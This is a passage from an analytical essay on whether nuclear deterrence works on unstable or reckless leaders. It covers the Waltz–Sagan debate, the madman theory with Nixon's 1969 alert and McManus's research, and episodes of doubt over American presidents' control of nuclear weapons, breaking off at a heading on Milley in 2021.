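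This matters for nuclear weapons because armed forces usually operate them. Sagan expects officers, more than civilians, to favour preventive war, which means attacking a rival before it grows stronger. Their training teaches them to define victory as defeating the enemy. They like offensive plans because these let them choose when and where to fight, and they tend to leave the postwar world to politicians. Many of the states that have sought the bomb have had military governments, or civilian ones too weak to control the army. In others, rulers fear a coup so much that they promote officers for loyalty rather than competence.

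Waltz expected soldiers to be more cautious than civilians, because generals dislike uncertainty and nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would look like. Sagan accepts that officers may be no keener than civilians on military intervention in general, but thinks they are keener on preventive war.

Sagan separates his argument from what he calls the psychological critique of deterrence, which holds that some leaders lack the intelligence or emotional stability to make deterrence work. His theory predicts trouble even under a calm and intelligent ruler, so it does not directly support the argument about unstable leaders. But it suggests two ways an organisation could make such a leader more dangerous. The leader's beliefs about *q* and *W* come from reports that other people write and filter, and officers who owe their jobs to loyalty are presumably less likely to question a terrible order.

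Sagan said in a debate with Waltz at Columbia University that "imperfect, normal human beings" manage nuclear weapons inside imperfect, normal organisations (*A nuclear Iran*, 2007).

Sagan's best counter-example is the Kargil War. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers slipped into Indian-controlled Kashmir, and more than a thousand soldiers died in the fighting. Sagan writes in *Sagan Responds* that Pakistan's generals had thought their new arsenal would shield them, letting them do this without starting a war. Waltz had just written that states with nuclear weapons "have never fought one another". Two years later he wrote, more cautiously, that no two of them had fought a full-scale war. Kargil suggests that both men were partly right, since the bomb made Pakistan's generals bolder, but the war stayed limited and neither side used a nuclear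 weapon.

Sagan also brought up Adolf Hitler, who did not fear the consequences of war and who by 1945 thought the German people deserved destruction because they had failed him. He is the clearest exception to the rule that leaders want to preserve the country they govern. But by then Hitler had already lost the war and had effectively nothing left to protect. Sagan said he would want the United States to keep a nuclear arsenal if it faced an aggressive leader like Hitler today, so he evidently thinks deterrence has some chance of working even against such a leader.

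Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, joked in Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) that the debate was unfair because a single disaster would prove Sagan's point and refute Waltz's. That is true of Waltz's more absolute statements. But a weaker version of his view, that nuclear weapons prevent more deaths than they cause, could still be true after one disaster if it were small enough.

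### When nerve decides the outcome

Waltz and Sagan both ask whether states will manage their nuclear weapons sensibly. The historian Marc Trachtenberg thought this missed the main danger. In *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, his 2002 review of their book for *The National Interest*, he complained that Sagan seems to have no objection to nuclear weapons in safe and competent hands, which concedes most of what Waltz wants.

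Waltz imagined an attacker who considers the likely losses and decides not to start a war. Trachtenberg replied that wars often begin without a clear attacker. In 1939 neither Britain nor Germany wanted to fight the other over Poland, but each hoped the other would give way. If both had had nuclear weapons, it is hard to say which would have backed down.

The same problem would arise if everybody believed Waltz. A leader who is sure that the other side will yield rather than risk a nuclear war has a strong incentive to make threats. If both leaders think this way, neither will yield. The economist Thomas Schelling called such confrontations "contests in risk-taking", in which the side with the stronger nerves wins and the size of the armies matters less. Trachtenberg concluded that in a world of secure nuclear forces, leaders would benefit from resolve and perhaps, in the end, from recklessness.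 Merely seeming reckless might also help a leader in such a contest.

In most of politics, reckless people eventually suffer for it, but a reckless leader may do better than a careful one in nuclear crises for years, until he faces an opponent who does not give way. Neither Waltz nor Sagan says much about how this affects the argument about unstable leaders.

Trachtenberg also disputes Waltz's reading of the Cold War. Soviet foreign policy became harder rather than more cautious after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Waltz noted that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American commanders could promise to destroy only 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and he thought this ruled out an attack. Trachtenberg thinks the United States would probably have invaded at the end of October without a settlement, even though it believed some of the missiles would be working by then.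 He credits the calmer years after 1963 largely to political understandings between the superpowers.

Waltz does not seem to have answered Trachtenberg directly, but his 1981 paper contains part of a reply. A state defending its own territory usually has a stronger will than one trying to take another's, and both sides know it, so a contest of nerve should rarely get far. This argument works for a plain invasion but less well for Berlin or Kashmir, where each government can sincerely see itself as the defender.

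### Mao, Castro, Saddam and Kim

Four leaders are useful test cases because people at the time feared that each might not respond to nuclear threats in the normal way.

In a 1957 speech to communist parties in Moscow, Mao Zedong guessed that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people (*Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong’s Speech*). He said that even losing half "would not be that bad", because the survivors would live in a socialist world and the population would recover within a century.

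The rest of Mao's speech is less wild. He called the prospect very scary, spoke of a war that the enemy would force on China, and said the communist countries needed fifteen years of peace. He was also trying to persuade his allies not to fear the United States. China had no bomb of its own until 1964.

Waltz argued that Mao's China became much less warlike once it had nuclear weapons, and that it was careful abroad even during the Cultural Revolution. That is roughly right, with one large exception. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed island, although the Soviet arsenal was far bigger than China's. After months of clashes and Soviet hints of a nuclear strike, China agreed to talks. What Mao said was a poor guide to what he would do. He took a serious risk but then responded to a threat, so it seems deterrence could still restrain him.

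Fidel Castro is a harder case for Waltz. On 26 October 1962, at the height of the missile crisis, the Cuban leader wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that he expected an American attack within 24 to 72 hours. If the Americans invaded to occupy the island, he wrote, that would be "the moment to eliminate this danger forever", however harsh the solution (letters between Khrushchev and Castro, 1962, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*). A translation from the copy in the Russian archives, Castro's *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962), is milder and has only the right moment for "considering" it.

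Khrushchev replied to Castro's letter on 30 October. He said that Castro had proposed a nuclear first strike, which would have started a world war, and that Cuba would have burned first. "I find your proposal to be wrong," he wrote. He left out Castro's condition that the Americans must have invaded first. Still, Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) presents the letter as a sign that Castro was ready to sacrifice his country for socialism.

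On another reading, based on the formula, a sane leader in Castro's position might have given the same advice. Castro thought an air attack more likely than an invasion, and he advised a nuclear strike only if the Americans invaded to occupy the island. By then his government would have been close to its end, so *W* would have been very high and the threat of retaliation could have added little. In the meantime he could still respond to costs, and two days later he agreed to stop his anti-aircraft batteries from firing during negotiations. The letters contain no sign that he was confused.

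Castro had no authority over the nuclear weapons in Cuba, which belonged to the Soviet forces. The case therefore shows deterrence working on Khrushchev, who had much to lose. It also left one of the few written records of a head of government recommending nuclear war while knowing that his country would probably not survive it. If Cuba had owned the missiles, the outcome might well have depended on whether the Americans invaded.

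Trachtenberg quotes Waltz as saying that a nuclear Iraq would have been more cautious than a non-nuclear one. But Waltz also said that the United States might have had to settle for an embargo if it had thought Iraq had a few bombs when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. By Waltz's own account, then, a bomb could have helped Saddam Hussein keep Kuwait.

Saddam seems to have had a similar plan. He told officials in the late 1970s that an Arab bomb would deter Israel from using its nuclear weapons while Arab armies fought a conventional war, according to recordings and papers that American forces captured after the 2003 invasion. His goal was very dangerous, but the calculation was sensible and included deterrence, since he expected fear of nuclear weapons to restrain both sides.

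Saddam's behaviour in the 1991 Gulf War fits that picture. Iraq fired missiles at Israel, a nuclear-armed state, but used conventional warheads although it also had chemical ones. He apparently did not want to escalate further. His misjudgements are the greater worry. He expected to get away with seizing Kuwait, and Braut-Hegghammer found that his scientists hid bad news from him. With nuclear weapons, he could have blundered into a nuclear war even if he did not want one.

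**Kim Jong Un** of North Korea is the only one of the four leaders still in power, and there is little reliable information about how he makes decisions. Critics of Waltz often point to North Korea's attacks on the South. *Rationality and Nuclear Weapons*, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, cites the torpedoing of a South Korean ship and the shelling of an island, neither of which brought major consequences for the North. Both attacks happened in 2010, when Kim's father was in charge, so they are evidence that a nuclear state can feel free to attack its neighbour, but not about Kim's own judgement.

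Since taking power in December 2011, Kim has tested nuclear weapons four times and repeatedly threatened the United States, but he has not started a war. In August 2017 his army announced a plan to fire missiles into the sea near Guam, an American territory, but Kim postponed it. This suggests that he wants to stay in power. The danger is greatest if he believes an enemy is about to kill him. He would then be in the situation Castro described, but with his own nuclear arsenal. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system.

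### The dispute over Iran

This argument has mattered most for policy in the case of Iran. In *Why Iran Should Get the Bomb*, Waltz (2012) argued that a nuclear-armed Iran would probably be the best outcome of the crisis over its nuclear programme. Israel had been the only nuclear power in the Middle East for decades, and he thought this imbalance was the cause of the crisis.

Waltz dismissed the fear of "mad mullahs", arguing that "perfectly sane ayatollahs" ran Iranian policy and wanted to survive like any other leaders. Iran had threatened to close the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which much of the world's oil travels, but did not try to when the European Union announced an oil embargo in January 2012. Waltz inferred that Iran's leaders did not want to provoke a devastating American response.

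Sagan's objection was mostly about who would control the weapons. In the 2007 debate he complained that people discussed Iran as if it were a single actor, without asking who inside the state would manage a bomb. In 2010 he said that the possibility of leaders like Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, getting nuclear weapons was a reason to stop proliferation. In *The Dangers of Deterrence*, Robbins (2007) challenged people who thought an Iranian arsenal would have little practical use to explain why Iran was seeking one. Waltz's answer was that Iran wanted security, which is at least as plausible as a plan for aggression.

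Iran's rulers might be quite rational and still use a bomb as cover for more attacks by the armed groups they support. This objection seems stronger than the claim that they are irrational. Waltz replied that such behavior would go against the record of every nuclear state since 1945. But Pakistan's generals did roughly this at Kargil, and Trachtenberg's account of Soviet policy after 1949 suggests something similar.

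Events in 2025 and 2026 gave each side new evidence. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran gave warning before it fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, and nobody there died. Iran's response was careful, much as Waltz would have predicted. The attacks on Iran, which had no bomb, also fit his claim that nobody threatens the vital interests of a state that has one, and they give Iran's rulers a stronger reason to want one.

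However, the restraint Waltz described in 2012 was that of a government facing sanctions that still had a great deal to lose. Rulers who expect a war to end their regime, as Iran's may have during the 2026 war with the United States, have a much higher *W*. The case that deterrence would work on Iran is therefore fairly good in peacetime but much weaker in a war for the regime's survival. The same is true of most governments, whatever their leaders' mental state.

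### What can eighty years without nuclear use show?

In the 2007 debate, Waltz said that deterrence had worked "100 percent of the time" and told his audience to sleep well. The long record of non-use is evidence that most leaders in most circumstances will not launch, but it is much weaker evidence about the few who might.

Of the four leaders above, only Mao and Kim have had nuclear weapons. Neither has used them, though Kim is still in power. If every leader of this kind had a 78% chance of using nuclear weapons at some point while in power, the chance that two would both refrain would be 0.22 × 0.22, or about 5%. By the usual statistical standard, two cases without a launch therefore only just rule out a rate of 78%, and even ten would be compatible with a rate of about 26%. Nobody thinks the true rate is anywhere near this high, but they base that on what they know about human beings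 and governments, not on the record of these leaders.

The record also does not show why nobody launched. Some leaders may have feared retaliation, some may never have wanted to use the weapons, others may have faced no serious crisis, and advisers may have talked a few out of it. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, describes work on this kind of question as writing "the history that never happened". He notes that good historians accept uncertainty and are wary of general lessons, which disappoints policymakers who want to know what to do.

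The nuclear past has been peaceful, but it contains few tests of whether deterrence would restrain a desperate or severely impaired leader. This makes it less odd than Waltz thought to expect an unhappy future. Most nuclear-armed leaders have spent most of their time in office with a secure government, working advisers and no enemy army approaching. Under those conditions, deterrence should work on nearly anyone who can still weigh a loss. Very few leaders have had the power to launch while believing they were about to lose everything, and there is no publicly known case of a leader trying to launch while too impaired to think about the consequences.

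## Does a leader gain by seeming mad?

If nuclear crises reward recklessness, as Trachtenberg feared, a sane leader has a reason to seem reckless. This idea, the madman theory, grew out of a problem with nuclear threats. A state that carried one out against a nuclear-armed opponent could be ruined in return, so the opponent may assume the threat is a bluff. The threat is easier to believe if the leader making it does not seem to weigh the consequences.

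Daniel Ellsberg, the strategist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, gave a lecture called "The Political Uses of Madness" at the Boston Public Library in March 1959. Roseanne McManus, in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, calls it the first and most complete version of the argument. Ellsberg imagined a blackmailer who threatens another state with war, and described two ways he could be "convincingly mad". He could be unpredictable, so that his victim thinks he is "at least 1% likely to do anything". Or he could calculate sensibly from strange values, such as not minding war or accepting nothing short of total victory.

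Thomas Schelling similarly wrote in the 1960s that it does not always help to be or to seem "fully rational, cool-headed, and in control of oneself". He compared leaders who are or seem irrational to mental patients who get their way because people have to take their threats of suicide seriously. Ellsberg later told McManus that he had meant his lecture as a warning about how America's enemies might behave, not as advice to American leaders.

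### A threat in numbers

Suppose a leader demands a strip of land from a neighbouring state. The neighbour would lose 10 by giving up the land and 100 in a war. If the leader seems sane, the neighbour might put the chance of an attack at 1%, because the war would ruin the leader too. The expected loss from refusing is then 1, which is less than 10, so the neighbour refuses. If the leader seems mad and the neighbour raises its estimate to 20%, the expected loss from refusing is 20, so it gives in and the leader gets the land without a fight.

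This assumes that giving in ends the danger. But a leader who would start a ruinous war over a strip of land might also attack after getting it. If the neighbour puts that chance at 15%, it expects to lose 25 by giving in (10 for the land and 15 for the remaining risk of war) and 20 by refusing, so it refuses again.

Let *r* be the chance of an attack if the neighbour refuses, and *y* the chance if it yields. Yielding is the better choice when:

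100*r* > 10 + 100*y*, or *r* − *y* > 10%

Looking dangerous helps a leader only if the danger depends on what the neighbour does. As Schelling put it, "One more step and I shoot" works only with an implied promise not to shoot if the other person stops. It can be hard to make such a promise believable. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and a reputation for madness probably makes it worse.

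### The nuclear alert of October 1969

President Richard Nixon gave the theory its name. According to a memoir by his chief of staff, H.R. Haldeman, Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to hear that nobody could restrain him when he was angry and that he had "his hand on the nuclear button". Ellsberg doubts that Nixon got the idea from him.

Nixon more likely got the idea from Dwight Eisenhower, whose vice president he had been. Eisenhower believed that his nuclear threats to China had helped to end the Korean War in 1953. According to the National Security Archive (2023), State Department officials looked for the warning he remembered and found no record of one in such specific terms. Even if China's leaders heard some version of it, other considerations probably mattered more to them. Nixon's confidence in nuclear threats may therefore have rested on a mistaken belief that they had worked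 in Korea.

In July 1969 Nixon used a French intermediary to warn North Vietnam of "measures of great consequence and force" if peace talks had not produced a solution by 1 November. His aides planned to mine the country's harbours and bomb its cities and industry. A planning paper from September included nuclear strikes on three mountain passes and two railway lines. Nixon called off the attack in October. His Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, had argued that the military's version of the plan would not be decisive, and Nixon worried about a backlash from antiwar demonstrators. He ordered a secret worldwide nuclear alert instead.

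The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Increased Readiness Posture* (1969) ordered Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, to take actions that would be "discernible to the Soviets" but not threatening. From 13 October the command stopped its training flights and put more bombers on ground alert. The navy sent as many missile submarines to sea as it could, and its ships shadowed Soviet merchant vessels on their way to North Vietnam.

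The last phase, Giant Lance, began on 27 October. Eighteen B-52 bombers took off with thermonuclear weapons and flew 18-hour patrols over the polar ice cap, according to a passage from Scott Sagan and the historian Jeremi Suri in Common Dreams' *Nixon's Madman Strategy* (2005). The order in Burr and Kimball (2002), *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy*, places the bombers' orbit over eastern Alaska, so popular accounts, which often put them at the edge of Soviet territory, may exaggerate. The alert ended on 30 October.

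Nixon apparently hoped Soviet leaders would think he was losing patience over Vietnam and might do something terrible, and would then press North Vietnam to compromise. On 17 October his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, told Haldeman about "signal-type activity" around the world meant to jar the Soviets and the North Vietnamese. In 1972 Kissinger told a Pentagon official that Nixon's strategy was to make the other side "think we might be 'crazy'".

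State Department historians are less sure. They had full access to the classified record and still found no definitive explanation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*. The alert might also have been meant to deter the Soviet Union from attacking China's nuclear sites during the two countries' border crisis. Kissinger's remark to Haldeman and the planners' references to 1 November make Vietnam the more likely reason, though Nixon could have had both in mind.

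The alert had little visible effect, whatever its purpose. On 27 October the CIA reported no sign of acute Soviet concern, and North Vietnam did not change its position in the talks. The Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* suggests three possible reasons: Moscow may not have cared, may have had less influence over North Vietnam than Nixon believed, or may not have noticed.

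The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, warned his government that Nixon was "unable to control himself even in a conversation with a foreign ambassador", according to We Are The Mighty, a popular military website. If the quotation is accurate, Nixon made the impression he wanted, but apparently through his manner in a meeting rather than through the bombers. He still did not get a better deal.

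### What could have gone wrong

The alert overlapped with High Heels, an annual exercise in which commanders practised nuclear war procedures. An official at the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that the Soviets might intercept a practice message about using nuclear weapons while watching real American forces get ready. Laird wanted to postpone the alert, but Kissinger refused, so Laird limited the exercise to officials in the Washington area. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that a week into the alert, Laird's staff was still asking whether the risks were "manageable".

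The Soviet border crisis with China made a misreading more likely. Soviet leaders could have taken the alert for American preparations to help China in a war, which would have been a rational plan. Nixon wanted to look irrational, but he could not control how they interpreted the alert.

Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, concluded that Nixon's alert produced "the worst of all worlds" because it was both ineffective and dangerous. They found that officials fought some of his orders, ignored others and carried out many only in part, while some commanders did more than the White House had asked when that suited their own organisations. The alert was therefore only "loosely coupled" to Nixon's orders. This is a serious problem for the madman theory, because a leader who wants to send a carefully measured signal of madness has to rely on thousands of people with purposes of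 their own.

Sagan and Suri thought new nuclear states might be tempted to use their weapons in the same way, and saw this as another reason to stop proliferation. But one failed attempt doesn't show that the approach always fails, and Nixon's alert was a fairly weak test because it was secret, ambiguous and deliberately unthreatening.

### Leaders with a reputation for madness

To test the theory on many leaders, McManus, a political scientist at Pennsylvania State University, searched major English-language news sources from 1986 to 2010 for descriptions of leaders as mad. She used these to measure each leader's reputation for madness in each year. She wrote in Good Authority's *Perhaps Putin thinks acting crazy is a good strategy* (2022) that the press called fewer than 8% of leaders insane even once, and fewer than 2% regularly.

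The first part of the study tests whether seeming mad deters other states from starting disputes. It covers 62,384 cases, each pairing a possible attacker with a possible target in one year, and counts how often the attacker threatened, displayed or used force. The second part examines whether the target retaliated in 759 disputes that had already begun.

McManus corrected an error in the variable for relative military power in *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2020), which changed some of the results. In the corrected results, a reputation for madness weakens deterrence. If the ordinary risk for a pair of states is 1% a year, the model's coefficients imply a risk of about 1.6% when the target's leader has a slight reputation for madness and nearly 8% when the reputation is strong.

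A strong reputation for madness didn't help leaders who made threats either. In the average dispute, the target hit back 42% of the time. The coefficients imply that this rises to about 59% when the leader who started the dispute has such a reputation. A slight reputation for madness made no clear difference overall, but it helped leaders whose countries held less than about 40% of the two sides' combined military power.

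McManus explains this with the commitment problem. A strong state can do more harm after its opponent gives in, so its opponents have more reason to doubt that giving in will bring peace. The results for disputes fit this explanation, but the results for deterrence do not, because in deterrence a reputation for madness hurt weaker leaders more.

The finding on deterrence is the more robust of the two. It held in nearly all of McManus's checks, including one that left out English-speaking Western countries, where the press might be quick to call an enemy mad. But 12 of the 20 cases that most influenced the result involved Saddam Hussein. Some leaders may also have seemed mad because they were already provoking their neighbours. McManus adjusted for the disputes they had recently started, but that may not remove the problem.

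The finding on disputes depends on only about 14 cases in which a leader with a strong reputation for madness made the first move. It loses statistical significance in some checks, for example when McManus excludes press reports that only quote someone else calling a leader mad.

### Which kind of madness?

Even if leaders who seem mad don't benefit on average, one type might. McManus therefore separates leaders who seem to have extreme values from those who seem to act without weighing consequences. She also distinguishes madness that seems limited to certain issues or provocations from madness that seems part of the leader's character. The table shows the effect she expects from each combination and the case she uses to illustrate it.

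| | Extreme values | Acts without weighing consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited to certain situations** | Helpful: Hitler over the Sudetenland, 1938 | Possibly helpful: Khrushchev over Berlin |
| **Part of the leader's character** | Harmful: Saddam Hussein against George W. Bush | Harmful: Muammar Gaddafi against Ronald Reagan |

In the example above, a leader who is fanatical about a single issue raises *r* but leaves *y* low. In September 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, called Hitler "half mad". But he and his colleagues hoped that Hitler was extreme only about bringing Germans into one state and might be satisfied with the German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, which he demanded and got.

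Khrushchev seemed liable to lash out if provoked. American officials thought there was some chance he would carry out his 1958 threat over Berlin, but they did not give in. His reputation for madness later faded because his tirades did not lead to action. American officials came to think that no concession to Saddam or Gaddafi would bring lasting peace, and tried to remove them instead.

McManus offers these cases as illustrations, not proof, since military strength and determination also affected the outcomes. The Sudetenland case shows how quickly the advantage can disappear. In March 1939 Hitler occupied the Czech lands, where most people were not German. Britain then promised to defend Poland, and went to war when he attacked it.

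### Gains abroad and costs at home

Some research is more favorable to the theory. McManus cites psychological experiments in which people won concessions by showing anger or being emotionally inconsistent, and a mathematical model by Avidit Acharya and Edoardo Grillo in which pretending to be crazy sometimes helps.

*Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz 2023) reports five survey experiments. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give people different versions of the same scenario, such as one with a leader who seems mad and one with a leader who does not, and compare their answers. Random assignment avoids a weakness of McManus's data, in which leaders with a reputation for madness differed from other leaders in many other ways.

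Schwartz found that seeming mad gives a leader a limited advantage over foreign opponents, and described this as clearer support for the theory than most earlier research had found. But seeming mad also hurt leaders significantly at home, which could cancel some of the benefit. A leader presumably finds it harder to keep up a threat if the public thinks he or she is unfit to govern.

The two sets of findings can be reconciled. A survey can isolate a single threat, while a real opponent has to deal with the same leader for years and worry about the next demand. People answering a survey also have much less to lose than a government facing a nuclear attack. Schwartz's results are good evidence that apparent madness can make a threat more believable, and McManus's suggest that this is often not enough to make the other side give in. *Crazy Like a Fox?*, a recent CEIBS seminar abstract, draws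 the same distinction and adds that promises of peace lose the most credibility when a leader's reputation for madness is very strong.

An analysis in Fortune (2026) argues that conditions for the strategy have worsened since Nixon's time. Nixon faced cautious Soviet leaders, and his behaviour stood out because the rest of the American system looked controlled. Now that people share and mock threats online as soon as leaders make them, audiences can stop taking unpredictability seriously. The analysis argues from history and does not test its claim, but Khrushchev's fading reputation suggests that audiences got used to empty threats even before social media.

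### When nobody can tell whether it is an act

A leader who only pretends to be mad can still add to the danger of an unjustified launch, even though he does not intend to carry out his threat. His opponents cannot see his intentions, so they have to treat a convincing act as real.

Suppose the neighbour in the example could also attack first, and that destroying some of the leader's weapons before he could use them would limit its loss to 40. With *r* at 20% and *y* at 15%, attacking is the worst of the three choices. If the leader's performance pushes *r* to 50% and *y* to 45%, the neighbour would lose 50 by refusing and 55 by yielding, so attacking first becomes its best choice, even though the leader may have been bluffing.

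Seeming mad is less likely to provoke a first strike between states with large, well-protected arsenals, because the attacker would suffer almost as much as in any other nuclear war. A new nuclear state usually starts with a few weapons that an enemy might hope to destroy, so its leader has more to fear from seeming mad. That leader may also be the most tempted to seem mad, since McManus found a benefit only for the weaker side.

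Sane leaders may pretend to be mad if they believe it works. So even if the pretence rarely works, that is only weak evidence that a leader who seems unstable really is. Nixon believed it worked because of a doubtful story about Korea, and Donald Trump has also praised unpredictability.

The people who carry out a leader's orders may also be unable to tell whether he is only pretending to be mad. In October 1969 commanders loaded nuclear weapons onto bombers and sent the bombers up without knowing why. A week after the alert ended, General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote to Laird that he could hardly judge its success, since "the objectives of the test are unknown". The orders might have looked the same if Nixon really had lost his judgement that month.

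Kehler told the Senate that he would have asked why a president was calling about nuclear weapons. That question is much less useful if officers are used to getting no answer. And the few aides who know about the pretence can explain away a real breakdown as part of the act.

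## What happened when American presidents were thought unstable?

If aides can mistake a real breakdown for an act, it matters what they do when they suspect a breakdown is real. Most of the evidence about how they respond comes from the United States. Since 1973 there have been at least five periods when people in or near the government worried about a president's control of nuclear weapons. The evidence for these episodes ranges from transcripts made at the time to unconfirmed stories.

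### Nixon's drinking and the 70 million

Richard Nixon's drinking is partly documented. On 11 October 1973, five days into a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the British prime minister's office asked for a telephone call with him. Henry Kissinger, who was both Secretary of State and national security adviser, wanted to put the British off. "When I talked to the President he was loaded," he told his deputy, according to the transcript Kissinger's staff kept.

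Two weeks later, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, hinted that he might send troops to Egypt. Kissinger, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger and a few others met in the White House that night without Nixon and raised the alert level of American forces around the world, including nuclear forces. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that he asked Alexander Haig, the chief of staff, whether to wake the president, and that Haig said no. Participants later disagreed about how much Nixon knew. Senior officials had apparently put nuclear forces on alert without the one person who could order their use, although an alert is very different from a launch.

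Nixon's remark about 70 million people is less certain. As Congress moved towards impeaching him over the Watergate scandal, he reportedly told a group of congressmen that he could go into his office, pick up the telephone, and in 25 minutes 70 million people would be dead. In another version, the figure is only "millions of people". Both versions depend on other people's memories. If Nixon did say it, he was describing his powers fairly accurately, and he may have meant it as a comment on the burden of the office. It alarmed the congressmen because he was about to lose that office.

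In April 1969, North Korea shot down an American spy plane and killed all 31 people on board. Anthony Summers and Robbyn Swan's biography of Nixon, *The Arrogance of Power* (2000), cites George Carver, a CIA specialist on Vietnam, as saying that Nixon, who was drunk, then ordered a tactical nuclear strike, and that Kissinger and the Joint Chiefs agreed to do nothing until he sobered up. Carver had died years before the book came out. Declassified papers show that planners drew up options for nuclear strikes on North Korea that summer, but no known document records an order to carry one out.

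### Schlesinger's instruction

Schlesinger took the best-known precaution of Nixon's last weeks. He later said he had told military commanders to check with him or Kissinger before carrying out a nuclear order, or any other unusual order, from the president. The journalist Garrett Graff wrote in *Politico* in 2017 that Schlesinger thought Nixon was depressed and drinking heavily. Senator Alan Cranston had also phoned Schlesinger to warn him about "a berserk president".

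Schlesinger very probably took some precaution against unusual orders from the Nixon White House. In late August 1974, about two weeks after Nixon resigned, newspapers reported that Schlesinger had watched for such orders bypassing the normal chain of command. The reports appeared too soon for retelling to have exaggerated the story much.

The evidence that the instruction covered nuclear weapons is weaker. The first reports and Seymour Hersh's 1983 reconstruction in *The Atlantic* were mainly about orders to troops. In Hersh's account, Schlesinger feared that Nixon might use forces near Washington to stay in power. No written copy of the instruction has been found. The main source is Schlesinger himself, and the story flatters him. Over the years he may have merged his worry about a coup with one about nuclear weapons.

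It is also unclear whether the instruction would have worked. A president who wanted to launch could call the Pentagon's command centre directly, so a promise from senior generals would have made no difference unless the duty officers there knew about it. Officers who did know would have had to choose between a genuine order from the president and a spoken request from the Secretary of Defense.

Schlesinger had some standing to make the request, because ordinary military orders went from the president through the Secretary of Defense to the commanders. Kissinger was not in that chain, and neither man had a legal right to block a nuclear order that Nixon insisted on. The arrangement could also have been dangerous in a real attack. Soviet missiles would have arrived in half an hour, and officers might have spent several of those minutes looking for Schlesinger or Kissinger. This was the always/never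 dilemma again, but nobody had studied the trade-off or told the next president about it.

### The afternoon Reagan was shot

On 30 March 1981 John Hinckley shot President Ronald Reagan outside a Washington hotel, and the bullet stopped about an inch from his heart. Nobody thought Reagan was unstable, but for several hours the only person with launch authority was in surgery or unconscious.

Knight-Boyle recounts that Reagan was separated from the military aide who carried the football. Hospital staff cut off his clothes and threw them away, along with the card that held his codes. The FBI later recovered the card from a bin. Other accounts differ on where the card was and how long the FBI kept it as evidence. A stranger could not have used the card to start a war, but without it Reagan would have had a harder time proving his identity if he had woken to news of a Soviet attack.

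Other presidents have reportedly been careless with the card. Bill Clinton is said to have lost his for months, and Jimmy Carter is rumoured to have sent his to the dry cleaner's in a suit pocket.

The confusion over who was in charge is unusually well documented because Richard Allen, the national security adviser, put a tape recorder on the table in the White House Situation Room and published parts of the transcript in *The Atlantic* in 2001. Vice President George H. W. Bush was on a plane in Texas without a secure voice link. Haig, now Secretary of State, told the others that "the helm is right here", meaning his own chair, until Bush returned. He then went upstairs and told reporters, "I am in control here." He also told them, wrongly, that the Secretary of State was next in line after the vice president. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate both come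 before the Secretary of State.

Haig had assured the reporters that no alert measures were necessary. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, had meanwhile told bomber crews to increase their readiness, partly because Soviet submarines were closer to the coast than usual. The two men argued about it on the tape. Weinberger thought that if neither Reagan nor Bush could be reached, control of the forces passed to him, not Haig.

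White House lawyers had drafted papers to transfer Reagan's powers to Bush, but an aide put them in a safe and nobody signed them. Legally, Reagan still held sole authority while he was under anaesthetic. If a warning of attack had come that afternoon, the most likely result would have been a delay or a quarrel, not a reckless launch. Still, experienced officials quickly became unsure who was allowed to decide, which is worrying in a system that assumes a decision within minutes.

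Reagan's doctors diagnosed Alzheimer's disease five years after he left office. People disagree about whether it affected him while he was president, and there is no public record of anyone taking precautions over nuclear weapons because of it.

### Trump and North Korea in 2017

In July 2017 North Korea tested two missiles that could probably reach the American mainland. On 8 August President Donald Trump warned that further North Korean threats would meet "fire and fury like the world has never seen". The following month he told the United Nations General Assembly that if the United States was forced to defend itself or its allies, it would have to "totally destroy" North Korea. In January 2018 he wrote online that his nuclear button was bigger than Kim Jong Un's and that it worked.

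All of this was public, but accounts of what Trump said in private depend on people's memories. Michael Schmidt, a *New York Times* reporter, wrote in a 2023 afterword to his book *Donald Trump v. The United States* that Trump had talked in 2017 about using a nuclear weapon against North Korea and blaming another country. According to Schmidt, John Kelly, the chief of staff, argued that it would be hard to avoid the blame. If the account is accurate, Trump raised the idea and Kelly talked him out of it, but Schmidt does not report that Trump ordered a strike.

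In October 2017 Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, told *The New York Times* that Trump's threats could put the country on the path to a third world war. The next month he called the hearing at which Feaver and Kehler testified. No congressional committee had examined launch authority in this way since 1976.

Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said openly that the senators were holding the hearing because some of them feared the president was "so unstable" that he might order a nuclear strike far outside the national interest. When a senator asked what would happen if a commander objected and the president wanted to go ahead anyway, Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, answered, "I don't know exactly." The third witness, Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, warned against changing the whole system out of distrust of one president.

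The hearing did not change any law. Trump and Kim met in Singapore in June 2018, so the threats may have been a bargaining tactic, but neither the senators nor the officers could have known that in 2017. In a 2023 poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61% of Americans were still somewhat or very uncomfortable with the president's sole authority.

### Milley in January 2021

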